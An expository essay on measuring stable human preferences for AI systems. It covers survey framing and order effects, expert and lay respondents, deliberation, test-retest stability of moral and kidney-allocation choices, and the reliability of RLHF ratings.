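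In 1993 a panel appointed by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, concluded that well-run surveys could be a starting point for assessing damages in court. Under the panel's demanding rules, interviewers should question people in person and ask them to vote for or against a program at a stated cost. They should remind people what else they could spend the money on and what similar natural places would remain. They should also let people decline to vote, ask them to explain their votes, and check that they had understood. The panel considered a survey unreliable if its results did not vary enough with the size of the damage.

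The vote was a sensible choice because most adults have voted on whether to spend public money, while hardly anyone has priced a bird. However, a vote at a stated cost also shows respondents a number. Ariely and colleagues cite earlier experiments on public goods in which a higher figure in an initial yes-or-no question led people to offer more afterwards.

Most later surveys that tested for scope found that people would pay more for a larger amount of a good, but researchers still disagree about how much more is enough. The difference in price depends partly on whether the same people price both amounts. In another of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, people who started with a 100-second noise asked for an average of $3.78 to hear it, and people who started with a 600-second noise asked for $5.16, which is 37% more money for six times as much noise. But when each group then priced the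 other length, the first group raised its price to $7.15 for 600 seconds, and the second lowered its price to $2.01 for 100. Once people have given one price, they can see that they should be paid more for a longer noise. A test of scope is therefore much more demanding when each person sees only one size.

Another problem is *hypothetical bias*, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, a meta-analysis of 77 studies, puts the average overstatement at 21%. An earlier review by James Murphy and colleagues in 2005, which included donations and public goods, found a median overstatement of 35%, with a few studies far above that. Researchers can calculate these figures only for things people can actually pay for. Nobody knows the right correction for a species or a semi-sentient teddy bear, and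 there is little reason to expect it to match the correction for consumer goods such as chocolate.

### Whether practice reveals a preference

The economist Charles Plott disputes the conclusion that people make up their preferences as they go. According to his *discovered preference hypothesis*, published in 1996, people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Their first answers in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive and erratic. After they make the decision several times, with something at stake and a chance to see the results, their choices become stable. On this view, most of the experiments above recorded people's first attempts.

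Experience reduces some anomalies. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If the item they received had made no difference, about half would have swapped. About 23% of ordinary collectors did, compared with about 45% of professional dealers. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch bets being played before they chose between them or priced them. This made the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic had discovered less common, although they still outnumbered reversals in the opposite direction.

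Markets can also bring people's valuations closer together, but this does not prove that people have discovered what something is worth to them. Before Ioannidis and colleagues' participants traded their wine, their prices were on average €2.06 from their group's average, compared with €1.64 afterwards. When Ariely and his colleagues had groups of students bid in an auction for the chance to be paid to listen to the noise, bids within each group also converged. But groups that started with an anchor of 10 cents ended up with much lower bids than groups that started with one dollar, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking, because the students had learned what to ask for from others who had begun with the same arbitrary number.

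The students who reversed their preferences between bets are another ambiguous case. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of those who had played for real money and explained that their answers were inconsistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after the experimenter showed how someone could exploit the inconsistency by trading bets with them until they ran out of points. Two refused to change anything. Plott could say that the nine who changed an answer had discovered what they wanted, but they may instead have given in to an experimenter who was plainly trying to change their minds.

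Even if Plott is right about wine and sports cards, his hypothesis gives little reason to trust people's answers about cases that occur only once. Practice works by letting people make a choice, experience the result and choose again. Armstrong's shareholders can find out whether they enjoy owning a teddy bear with human brain tissue only after the company has made the bears and closed for good. They can practise on parts of the problem, such as choosing between cash and goods, but not on whether the bears should exist. If preferences emerge through practice, a first answer to that question is the kind Plott would trust least.

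### Testing a question on separate groups

A designer who can't give people practice can still measure how much their answers depend on the wording. The simplest way is to divide respondents at random and ask each group a different version of the question. Klein and colleagues describe a classic example from 1941, in which 62% of one group of Americans said that the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% of another group said that it should forbid them. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found a larger effect.

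The groups have to be separate because people who see both versions usually notice that they are equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman gave people two choices between gambles, and 73% picked a combination that was certain to be worse than another one available to them. When they showed a different group the two combinations side by side, with the outcomes already added up, nobody picked the worse one. Showing people both versions might improve their answers, but it would hide how much a single version influences them.

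Suppose a designer asks 400 shareholders about the teddy bears. Half read "Should the company go ahead?" and half read "Should the company hold back?" Within each half, 100 people answer before a question about selling donated human tissue, and 100 answer after it. The invented figures below show the percentage of each of the four groups that wants the company to make the bears.

| Wording (invented figures) | Bears question first | Tissue question first |
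|---|---|---|
| "Should the company go ahead?" | 62% | 41% |
| "Should the company hold back?" | 58% | 37% |

The average is 51.5% for "go ahead" and 47.5% for "hold back". With 200 people on each side, a difference of up to about 10 points could easily be chance, so this 4-point difference doesn't show that the wording matters. The order makes a difference of 21 points, from 60% to 39%, which is much too large to be chance.

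Overall, 49.5% of the shareholders are in favor, but a clear majority supports the bears in one order and a clear majority opposes them in the other. A program given only the overall figure might wrongly treat the shareholders as evenly divided, or treat each of them as finding the question close. At least 21% of shareholders would give a different answer if the order changed. The true share could be far higher, because people who switch from yes to no cancel out those who switch from no to yes. For the same reason, equal percentages in all four groups would not prove that individuals' answers were stable.

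The result also doesn't show which order gives the better answer. The tissue question may have distracted people, or it may have reminded them of something they care about. Klein and colleagues repeated another old experiment in which people were more willing to admit reporters from a hostile country if they had first said whether that country should admit reporters from theirs. Many of those people would presumably say that the first question made them think about fairness. The designer of the bear survey should therefore investigate the order effect instead of just averaging the answers from the two orders. One way is to ask new groups about bears that are identical except that they contain no human tissue. If the order then stops mattering, the tissue probably explains the difference between the two sets of answers.

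Another check is to change how people reply. One group could choose between the bears and a cash dividend, while others rate or price each option on its own. Ariely and colleagues mention a study in which people judged two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. When each person rated only one candidate, the first scored higher, because it is hard to tell whether 1,000 jobs is a lot. People who compared the two preferred the second. The same could easily happen with the bears, because their strangest features are obvious at once but their benefits are hard to judge without a comparison.

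The designer can also vary the stakes by describing a plan for 1,000 bears to some shareholders and a plan for 100,000 to others. The designer should work out beforehand what each interpretation of the answers predicts. Shareholders who want the bears for the prestige should lose interest if there are 100,000 of them. Shareholders who object to making even one should give the same answer whichever plan they see, so answers that don't vary with the number are not always a sign of carelessness.

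An answer that reports a settled preference should stay the same under any change of wording, order or format that leaves the relevant facts alone and gives people nothing new to consider. Invariance is therefore necessary for validity, but it is not sufficient, because an answer can be stable for the wrong reason. How much a designer learns from a stable answer depends on how often invalid answers are also stable. Suppose that half of all answers to strange questions are valid, and that 90% of the valid ones and 40% of the invalid ones pass an invariance test. An answer that passes then has a 69% chance of being valid. Passing a second test raises this to 84% if the two tests catch different mistakes. If every invalid answer that passes the first test also passes the second, the second test adds nothing.

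Survey designers can easily make mistakes of that sort without noticing. People who assumed that the Monetary Control Act was meant to fight inflation would probably have supported it regardless of the order, and regardless of whether the interviewer asked them to support or oppose it. In the invented survey, all four groups read the words "teddy bear", which suggest something soft and harmless. If those words made people more favorable, they did so equally in every group, so the table could not show the effect. To find out, the designer would need a fifth group that read about "an animal with human brain tissue".

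## Choosing and preparing respondents

Most participants in the experiments on wording were students or members of the public, who had a few minutes to answer a question they had probably never considered. A designer could instead look for better-qualified respondents, such as people who study strange cases for a living or who have lived through something similar. A designer could also prepare ordinary respondents by giving them information, time to think and other people to argue with.

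### Philosophers and order effects

Moral philosophers spend years judging imaginary cases, so their answers might depend less on how a question is asked. Some philosophers defend the method of cases on these grounds, arguing that surveys of the public are irrelevant because only trained judgments count. This reply is known as the *expertise defense*.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order of well-known dilemmas affects philosophers' judgments as much as other people's. Switch is the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man in front of the boxcar. People who read Push first usually condemn it, and many then judge Switch just as harshly. People who read Switch first tend to accept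 it but still condemn Push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order affected philosophers about as much as anyone else.

| Respondents | Rated both cases the same, Switch first | Rated both cases the same, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

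For their next experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations, compared with only 0.18 for Push. The study found no difference between philosophers and the others in these shifts, though it was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small one.

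Participants also answered versions of Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a deadly disease. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first problem they read described the outcomes as deaths, but 32% did when it described them as lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took up to twice as long, but the order and wording influenced them just as much. Most of the philosophers (62%) had already heard of framing effects, but this did not protect them. Neither did claiming expertise on the subject or having had a stable opinion about it beforehand. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two boxcar cases the same when they saw them in one order, and 56%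 did in the other. These subgroups were small, however, so the study could have missed a modest advantage.

One objection is that the answers to the disease problem were rational. "200 people will be saved" may suggest that at least 200 will live, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will die. If so, the two descriptions are not equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have had the same effect whenever people saw the wording. But answers to the second problem were much closer to an even split than answers to the first.

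A more alarming result from the earlier study, about the *doctrine of the double effect*, did not replicate. Under this doctrine, harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect. Schwitzgebel reported in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read Switch before Push, compared with 46% if they had read Push first. He suspected that philosophers were choosing principles to justify verdicts that the order had influenced. In the 2015 study the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference in the other direction that could easily be chance.

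In a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Joshua Knobe, the philosopher who thinks intuitions are robust across groups, offers a different explanation of framing effects. When he considers two versions of such a problem, it seems right to him to play safe in one and gamble in the other, but it also seems impossible that the right answer should differ between them. All three intuitions can be stable, even though they can't all be true. If so, experts show framing effects for the same reason that people who know about an optical illusion still see it.

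### Where training makes a difference

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, objects that philosophers in these experiments face a different task from people reading the trolley problem for the first time, because they already know the case and the principles used to explain it. She also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. An expert might have the same first reaction as anyone else but recognise it as fleeting and decline to build a theory on it. Kauppinen, in *Who’s Afraid of Trolleys?*, similarly argues that expertise with thought experiments involves considering a scenario in its theoretical context and alongside related ones, so a quick rating of an isolated case would not reveal it.

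Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose famous cases to give the experts their best chance, but it is more useful for a designer with an unfamiliar case to know whether training carries over to cases that nobody has taught. Researchers at the University of Warsaw tested this by following philosophy students for three and a half years. According to Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* (2023), the students' verdicts on two moral cases changed during and after the year they took an ethics course, but their verdicts on the experience machine did not. The researchers found no persuasive evidence that training affected judgments about cases not discussed in class, and suspect that students mostly adopted the standard verdicts their teachers gave them. The comparison group, students of cognitive science, had also taken some philosophy, which may have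 hidden part of any benefit.

The best evidence of an advantage for experts comes from *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, in which Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases. In one scenario, a man could save five swimmers by making a noise to divert a shark, which would then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. The wording had no significant effect on ethicists. But ethicists were susceptible to the framing in the disease problem, and the difference between the groups across all five scenarios was not statistically significant. The shark result would also not be significant after correcting for multiple tests. Horvath and Wiegmann expect it to hold up, but say that nobody can predict by reflection alone which biases experts will resist.

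Differences between the tasks may partly explain these results. Anyone trained to look for every consequence of an action will remember the fisherman when the question mentions only the swimmers. The pull of a sure gain and the influence of a previous case are harder to correct for, because no fact is missing from the question. Philosophers also do unusually well on short mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers, according to a study that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite, but answers to those puzzles can be marked right or wrong.

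Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop trustworthy intuitions when their field is regular enough to learn and they find out whether they were right. Chess players get this feedback when they misjudge a position and lose, but ethicists get none on their judgments about hypothetical runaway boxcars. Doctors learn more about whether a treatment worked than about whether the right patient received it. Clinicians also disagree over the quality of AI systems' replies. Experts' own confidence is little help in judging whether their intuitions are trustworthy. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought philosophical training contributed to it.

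### People who have lived with the outcome

Someone who has experienced an outcome may know things about it that argument could not reveal. People are often poor at *affective forecasting*, or predicting how they will feel. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, assistant professors expected being denied tenure to make them much less happy for years. But former assistant professors who had been denied tenure in the previous five years were not significantly less happy than those who had received it.

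Gilbert and other colleagues later tested the remedy of asking someone who has already had the experience. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a man. Some saw his photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's errors were about half as large as the first's, although most of the women believed the profile would help them predict more accurately.

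Part of the apparent error may come from mismatched questions. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that when people are asked how they will feel after an event, they predict their feelings about the event, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general. When the two questions matched, people predicted the strength of their feelings much more accurately. Gilbert and his colleague Timothy Wilson dispute this and maintain that the bias is real.

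Health economists face the same choice of respondent when they value an illness. In one common method, people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a worse state. If the answer is four, the state has a value of 0.4. In a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, the public gave life on dialysis a value of 0.39 and dialysis patients gave it 0.56. If a transplant restored full health, it would add 0.61 to the value of each later year by the public's rating and 0.44 by the patients'. The public's rating would therefore make the transplant look nearly 40% more valuable.

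Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) gave 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people handheld computers that asked about their mood at intervals for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, though the healthy people had expected them to be worse. The usual explanation is that healthy people think about what they would lose and overlook how well they would adapt. Preparation can reduce this error. Peter Ubel and colleagues found that people rated life with a disability more highly after thinking about how their feelings about past events had changed over time. Asking them to think about the parts of life that the disability would not affect did not raise their ratings.

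However, experience alone does not make a respondent reliable. Dylan Smith and colleagues found in 2006 that former colostomy patients would give up more of their remaining lives to avoid a colostomy than current patients would, although both groups knew what living with one was like. In a later study by Smith and colleagues, dialysis patients overestimated how much a kidney transplant would improve their lives, and after the operation they remembered their lives on dialysis as worse than they had reported at the time. Researchers also disagree about how general the gap between patients' and the public's ratings is. A 2006 meta-analysis found no significant difference, while another in 2010 found that patients gave higher ratings.

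Even an accurate patient rating may not suit every purpose. People who have come to terms with an illness may have found new pleasures or stopped hoping for much. England's health service has patients describe their condition on a standard questionnaire, but it uses a sample of the public to value each condition, partly because the public pays for treatment and anyone may need it.

### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

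The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices a person cannot do what these forecasts require. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, as when someone who has never seen colour sees it for the first time. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what the person cares about. Paul thinks having a first child is usually both.

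Her argument starts from the standard account of rational choice, in which people assign a value to each outcome, multiply it by the outcome's probability and choose the option with the highest total. When people consider having a child, much of the value depends on what being a parent will be like for them. They cannot know this beforehand, so they cannot assign the value or calculate the total. If parenthood also changes their preferences, they have to decide whether to use their current preferences or their future ones.

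Elizabeth Harman replies that people can learn from other people's testimony how good an experience is without knowing what it is like, much as the women learned about their dates. Richard Pettigrew treats the unknown value of an experience as one more uncertainty. Someone might think there is a 60% chance that parenthood will be worth 10 units more than staying childless and a 40% chance that it will be worth 5 less. The expected gain is then 4 units, even though the person cannot imagine either outcome. To account for changes in preferences, Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to the values of each past, present and future self.

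Paul answers that statistics describe other parents, and that someone who decides from them has set aside their own view of their future. She suggests that people choose instead based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like. This matters to a designer because a "yes" to an unfamiliar experience may express curiosity, which would make it weak evidence that the person expects to like the result.

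Both replies require someone who has already had the experience. A prospective parent can consult millions of parents, but nobody has owned one of Armstrong's teddy bears or spent a lifetime in the experience machine. Philosophers have no special access to such cases either. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence that they are not immune to the inconsistencies laypeople show about the machine, such as refusing to enter it but advising a stranger to do so. Paul's argument also covers only part of the question about the bears. Shareholders cannot know what owning one would be like, but they don't need to know that to object to making it.

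### Information, reflection and discussion

Telling people to think harder does little. *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) reports five studies with more than 1,800 people, in which those prompted to reflect carefully gave the same verdicts on philosophical cases as everyone else. Other research suggests that the instructions matter. PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which thinking about reasons made people's answers to a set of 48 dilemmas more sensitive to moral rules. This change in what people weighed does not by itself make their answers better.

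Giving respondents information and letting them discuss it with others has larger effects. In a *deliberative poll*, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, and spends a weekend discussing the issues in moderated small groups and questioning experts who disagree with one another. The participants then answer the questionnaire again. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought 526 American voters to Texas and surveyed a control group of 844 who stayed at home. Among the Republicans who attended, the share who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%. The control group changed far less, so news coverage during that period does not explain the shift.

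This comparison measures the combined effect of the preparation, and reading the briefing alone might change people's minds. An earlier experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, isolated the effect of discussion. Half the participants discussed expanding the local airport and then whether towns should share tax revenue, and the other half discussed the issues in reverse order. A questionnaire between the two sessions allowed a comparison of people who had discussed an issue with people who were about to. Discussion hardly changed opinions on the airport, which residents had been arguing about for years, but it had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few had thought about. Preparation may therefore have the most influence in unfamiliar cases, where respondents have the fewest settled views.

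In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) observed how such changes happen. They interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined serving on a hospital committee that allocates kidneys. Participants said which facts about patients should matter, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained why. Two of the pairs came from an earlier survey in which many people had changed their answers from one day to another.

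Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion while explaining it. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two reconsidered whether it should matter that a patient has dependents. Another had ruled out the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant as a factor, but began to treat it as a sign of the patient's quality of life when faced with two actual profiles. Six participants expressed uncertainty, and some wanted more information that they thought might change their choice. Keswani and colleagues point out that someone who makes different assumptions about the missing information on different occasions will give inconsistent answers. A study designer can prevent some of this inconsistency by stating the missing facts.

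The interviews had no comparison group, so we cannot tell how many people would have changed their minds without explaining themselves. They do show that people can take a decision rule from background information. The interviewers told everyone that patients live 5 to 10 years on dialysis on average, and several participants then counted time on the waiting list only when it reached that range. They may have been using a relevant fact sensibly, but a program trained on their choices would have learned a threshold that came from the briefing.

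### Corrections and new preferences

When a prepared respondent changes an answer, the designer needs to know what changed. Someone who stops supporting the Monetary Control Act after learning what it does has corrected a misunderstanding, while their view of inflation has stayed the same. Someone who leaves a discussion caring about a consideration that did not matter to them before has formed a new preference. The participant who changed position on working hours is harder to classify, because they had probably valued quality of life all along and only then noticed that working hours might be evidence of it.

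Asking conditional questions before giving respondents information can help show whether the information corrects a belief or creates a new preference. A designer could ask shareholders whether they would still want the company to make the bears if the bears could feel pain, and if they could not. Suppose a shareholder favors the plan because she believes the bears feel nothing, but says she would not want them made if they could feel pain. If evidence of pain then turns her against the plan, the information has corrected a belief. If another shareholder says that pain would make no difference, but turns against the plan because of it after an hour's discussion, he has probably acquired a new preference. The test is imperfect because people can mispredict their own reactions. A new preference may also be wiser than the old one, but a program should not record it as what the person wanted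 all along.

Discussion can also lead people to a conclusion that depends on who spoke first. In 2019, Michael Macy and colleagues sorted Americans into separate online "worlds" and asked them about issues on which the parties had no established position. In most worlds, participants could see whether the Democrats or the Republicans who had already answered were more favorable. The same proposal became a Democratic cause in some worlds and a Republican one in others, depending on the first few people to answer. Anyone who saw only one world would have mistaken the result for a real difference in values.

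Moderators and balanced materials seem to reduce the risk that group discussion will skew people's views. When Cass Sunstein and colleagues had groups of like-minded people in Colorado discuss politics, liberal groups became more liberal and conservative groups more conservative. A study of 21 deliberative polls, which use both moderators and balanced materials, found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more extreme or to adopt the views of their more privileged members.

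The designer can check for this by preparing several groups separately and varying the order of the arguments. Suppose eight groups of 15 shareholders discuss the bears, and a random four hear the case for the plan first. If all eight finish with about 65% in favor, the order did not determine the result. If the four groups that heard the case in favor first finish with the four highest levels of support, the order probably did, because chance alone would separate the two sets of groups this completely only 2 times in 70. Groups might also end up far apart for other reasons, such as a persuasive member. Some variation is normal, since support in a random group of 15 typically differs from the overall figure by about 13 points. The designer has to compare groups rather than individuals, because 15 people who have spent a day together do not give 15 independent answers.

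Agreement between groups is weak evidence if they all read the same briefing, so at least two people who disagree about the case should each write a version of the briefing.

### Matching respondents to the case

The right respondent for a question depends on what would settle it. Many strange cases raise several kinds of question, and the designer will get better answers by asking different people about each kind.

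| What the answer depends on | Whom to ask | How to prepare them or check their answers |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that somebody can verify | People who regularly find out whether such judgments were right | Ask for the evidence, and leave the final verdict to others |
| What an outcome is like to live with | People living with it now and people who used to | Record their moods as well as their overall ratings |
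| How to balance different people's interests | A random sample of everyone affected | Give balanced information to separate groups in different orders |
| What someone wants for themselves | That person | Pass on reports from similar people, and ask conditional questions first |

The bears don't fit this scheme well. Neuroscientists can describe the brain tissue, but they have never had feedback on whether something like the bears is sentient. There are no owners to interview, so the designer would have to find people with the nearest experience, perhaps people with assistance dogs, people who employ live-in carers, or the families of tissue donors. Each group would bring a different analogy, and the shareholders cannot agree on which analogy is right. Interviewing only the dog owners would bias the answers towards treating the bears as pets.

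## Repeating questions to measure stability

A suitable respondent with a balanced briefing may still give opposite answers on different days. Researchers can check for this by repeating the question, as Converse did in his three interviews. Surveys that gather moral preferences for AI systems almost always ask each question only once, so the people who use the answers don't know how many would change on a second asking. A few research groups have now measured how often answers change, mainly for choices about who should live and ratings of chatbots' replies.

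### Two measures

For a question with two possible answers, a person's *stability score* is the share of times they give their most common answer. Someone who picks Patient A 8 times out of 10 scores 80%. Nobody can score below 50%, because one of the two options must get at least half the replies. People who answer by tossing a coin still score above 50% on average, because one side tends to come up more often by luck. Their average score is 75% if asked twice, 62% if asked 10 times and 59% if asked 20 times, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the question was asked.

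The score also differs from the chance of getting the same answer twice. If a person has a 0.8 probability of picking Patient A each time, the probability that two answers match is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

For ratings on a scale, researchers usually report a *test-retest correlation*, which measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another. Suppose four people rate an action 1, 2, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The table gives three possible sets of ratings from the same people a week later.

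| Second ratings | Correlation | People who changed their rating | People who changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 6, 5 | 0.88 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 5, 2, 6 | 0.47 | 2 | 2 |

A perfect correlation is possible even if everyone changes their rating. A designer who needs a yes-or-no answer should therefore look at how many people switched between yes and no.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

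In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave participants six dilemmas in which someone can save a group of people by causing one death. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. Six to eight days later, 288 of them rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters renamed to make the repetition less obvious.

The correlation averaged 0.66. In a typical dilemma, 49% of people changed their rating and 14% changed sides. Those who changed sides moved by 3.6 points on average, more than half the length of the scale, so these were not just small shifts across the midpoint. Forty-six percent of participants did not change sides on any of the six dilemmas.

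Answers that were stable by one measure were sometimes less stable by the other. People changed sides least often (8%) about a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, yet the correlation for this case was only 0.61. The highest correlation, 0.74, was for a mother who could smother her crying baby to hide a group from soldiers, though 12% of people changed sides. Ratings of the surgeon were probably bunched at one end of the scale, where small changes can alter how people rank relative to one another without changing anyone's verdict.

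Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their result with other measures of moral judgment, whose correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and found that the dilemmas were about as stable. Most of those measures combine several answers into one score, which cancels some random variation, so single dilemmas did fairly well to match them. But they may still not be stable enough for classifying people's moral outlook from one dilemma, as some psychologists do. About one person in seven would be classified differently a week later, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider unacceptable.

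### Kidney choices and the decision boundary

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked members of the public which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The larger of the paper's two studies kept 52 participants, who saw each of these six pairs twice per session.

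In three of the repeated pairs, over 99% of all choices favored the same patient, and individuals' stability scores averaged 99% or more. People were divided on the other three pairs, and their stability scores averaged 86% to 88%. In one of these, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years and was looking after an elderly relative. The second would gain 20 years and could work longer hours, but had waited only 3 years, had nobody to look after and was obese. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

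Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In each of the contested pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they kept to it (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the pair just described). The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either, because the patients differed in all five features both in the contested pairs and in one of the pairs that nearly everyone agreed on.

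Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's choices and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two sessions with the same person matched on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for two different people. For a simulated respondent who followed fixed rules, the figure was still only 89%, because 60 answers are too few to reconstruct the rules exactly.

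A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Depending on the pair of patients, 6% to 20% of the answers to repeated questions differed from the person's usual choice. Answers were most stable when seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, and less stable when the features were evenly split.

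To find out how close a call each pair was for each person, the researchers estimated that person's decision boundary. They took the person's answers to the pairs that were not repeated and used logistic regression to calculate a weight $\beta_F$ for each feature $F$, such as years of life gained. The distance of patients A and B from the boundary is then

$$d = \left| \sum_F \beta_F (A_F - B_F) \right|.$$

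Suppose a person's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.2 for each year on the waiting list and −1 for each past violent crime. Patient A would gain 10 more years than B but has waited 4 years less. The sum is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is very close to the boundary at 0, where both choices are equally likely, and the model gives a 55% chance that the person will choose A. If B has also committed two violent crimes, the sum rises to 2.2 and the chance to 90%. In the study, each extra unit of distance from the boundary was associated with a stability score about 4 percentage points higher. People who gave weight to many features also answered less consistently than people who relied on a few.

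Boerstler and colleagues had found a similar pattern, but they calculated the weights from all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones. This is partly circular, because if someone wavers over a pair, a model fitted to those answers will tend to place the pair near the boundary. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by leaving out the repeated pairs when they calculated the weights.

The distance is only an estimate, because the formula assumes that people add up features. Someone who would never give a kidney to a violent criminal may be certain about a pair that the formula places on the boundary. Both samples also lost many people. Of the 1,410 who took part in the later study, only 404 passed the attention checks and completed enough sessions. They were presumably more conscientious than the others, so the figures may understate how much people in general waver.

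Boerstler and colleagues point out that a program that learns from a person's answers needs answers near the person's decision boundary to locate it exactly, but those answers are the least stable. Unstable answers do not always mean that the person has failed to report a preference. People who are indifferent between two patients can choose differently each day and still follow a consistent policy, even though the choice matters to the patients.

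### Ratings of AI systems

AI companies often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people rate highly. These ratings can be unstable even when no lives are at stake. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared two chatbot replies to questions they had once asked, and ten of them repeated their comparisons three days later. Those ten preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The gap could easily be chance in so small a sample, but it fits the kidney results. The researchers then tested their model only on the "much better" judgments, which gave them cleaner data but left the model untested on close calls.

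Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, searched two existing datasets for people who had contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies. In the dataset from *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests on a scale from 0 to 100. Many of the requests were borderline cases on which people were likely to disagree.

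Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories. They apply these categories to 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply from the same model.

| Category | What the rating reflects | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion on the matter | 25 | A polite response to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
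| Constructed preference | Whichever standard came to mind | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, not yet fully settled | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

These counts can't support a general claim that most unstable ratings are non-attitudes. The sample is small, and 18 of the 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks and other pleasantries, while the other seven concerned factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those was classified as a non-attitude. The researchers also used the type of content to help assign categories, so the link between pleasantries and non-attitudes partly results from how they classified the cases.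 Someone who scores a greeting 10 and then 100 may have a stable view that the greeting is fine but not know which number expresses it.

The overall rates of inconsistency are also hard to interpret. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points, although the same person had rated replies to nearly identical prompts. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies. In the others, the person may have thought that one reply was better. An appendix reports a rate of about 55% for a much larger set of pairs.

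The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Of 673 pairs of ratings, 240 (36%) differed by at least 15 points, but over half of the pairs were for requests that deserved different ratings, such as a mild and a graphic description of cruelty to a cat. The best evidence comes from three pairs of requests that, in the researchers' view, differed only in wording. For these, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for essentially the same thing.

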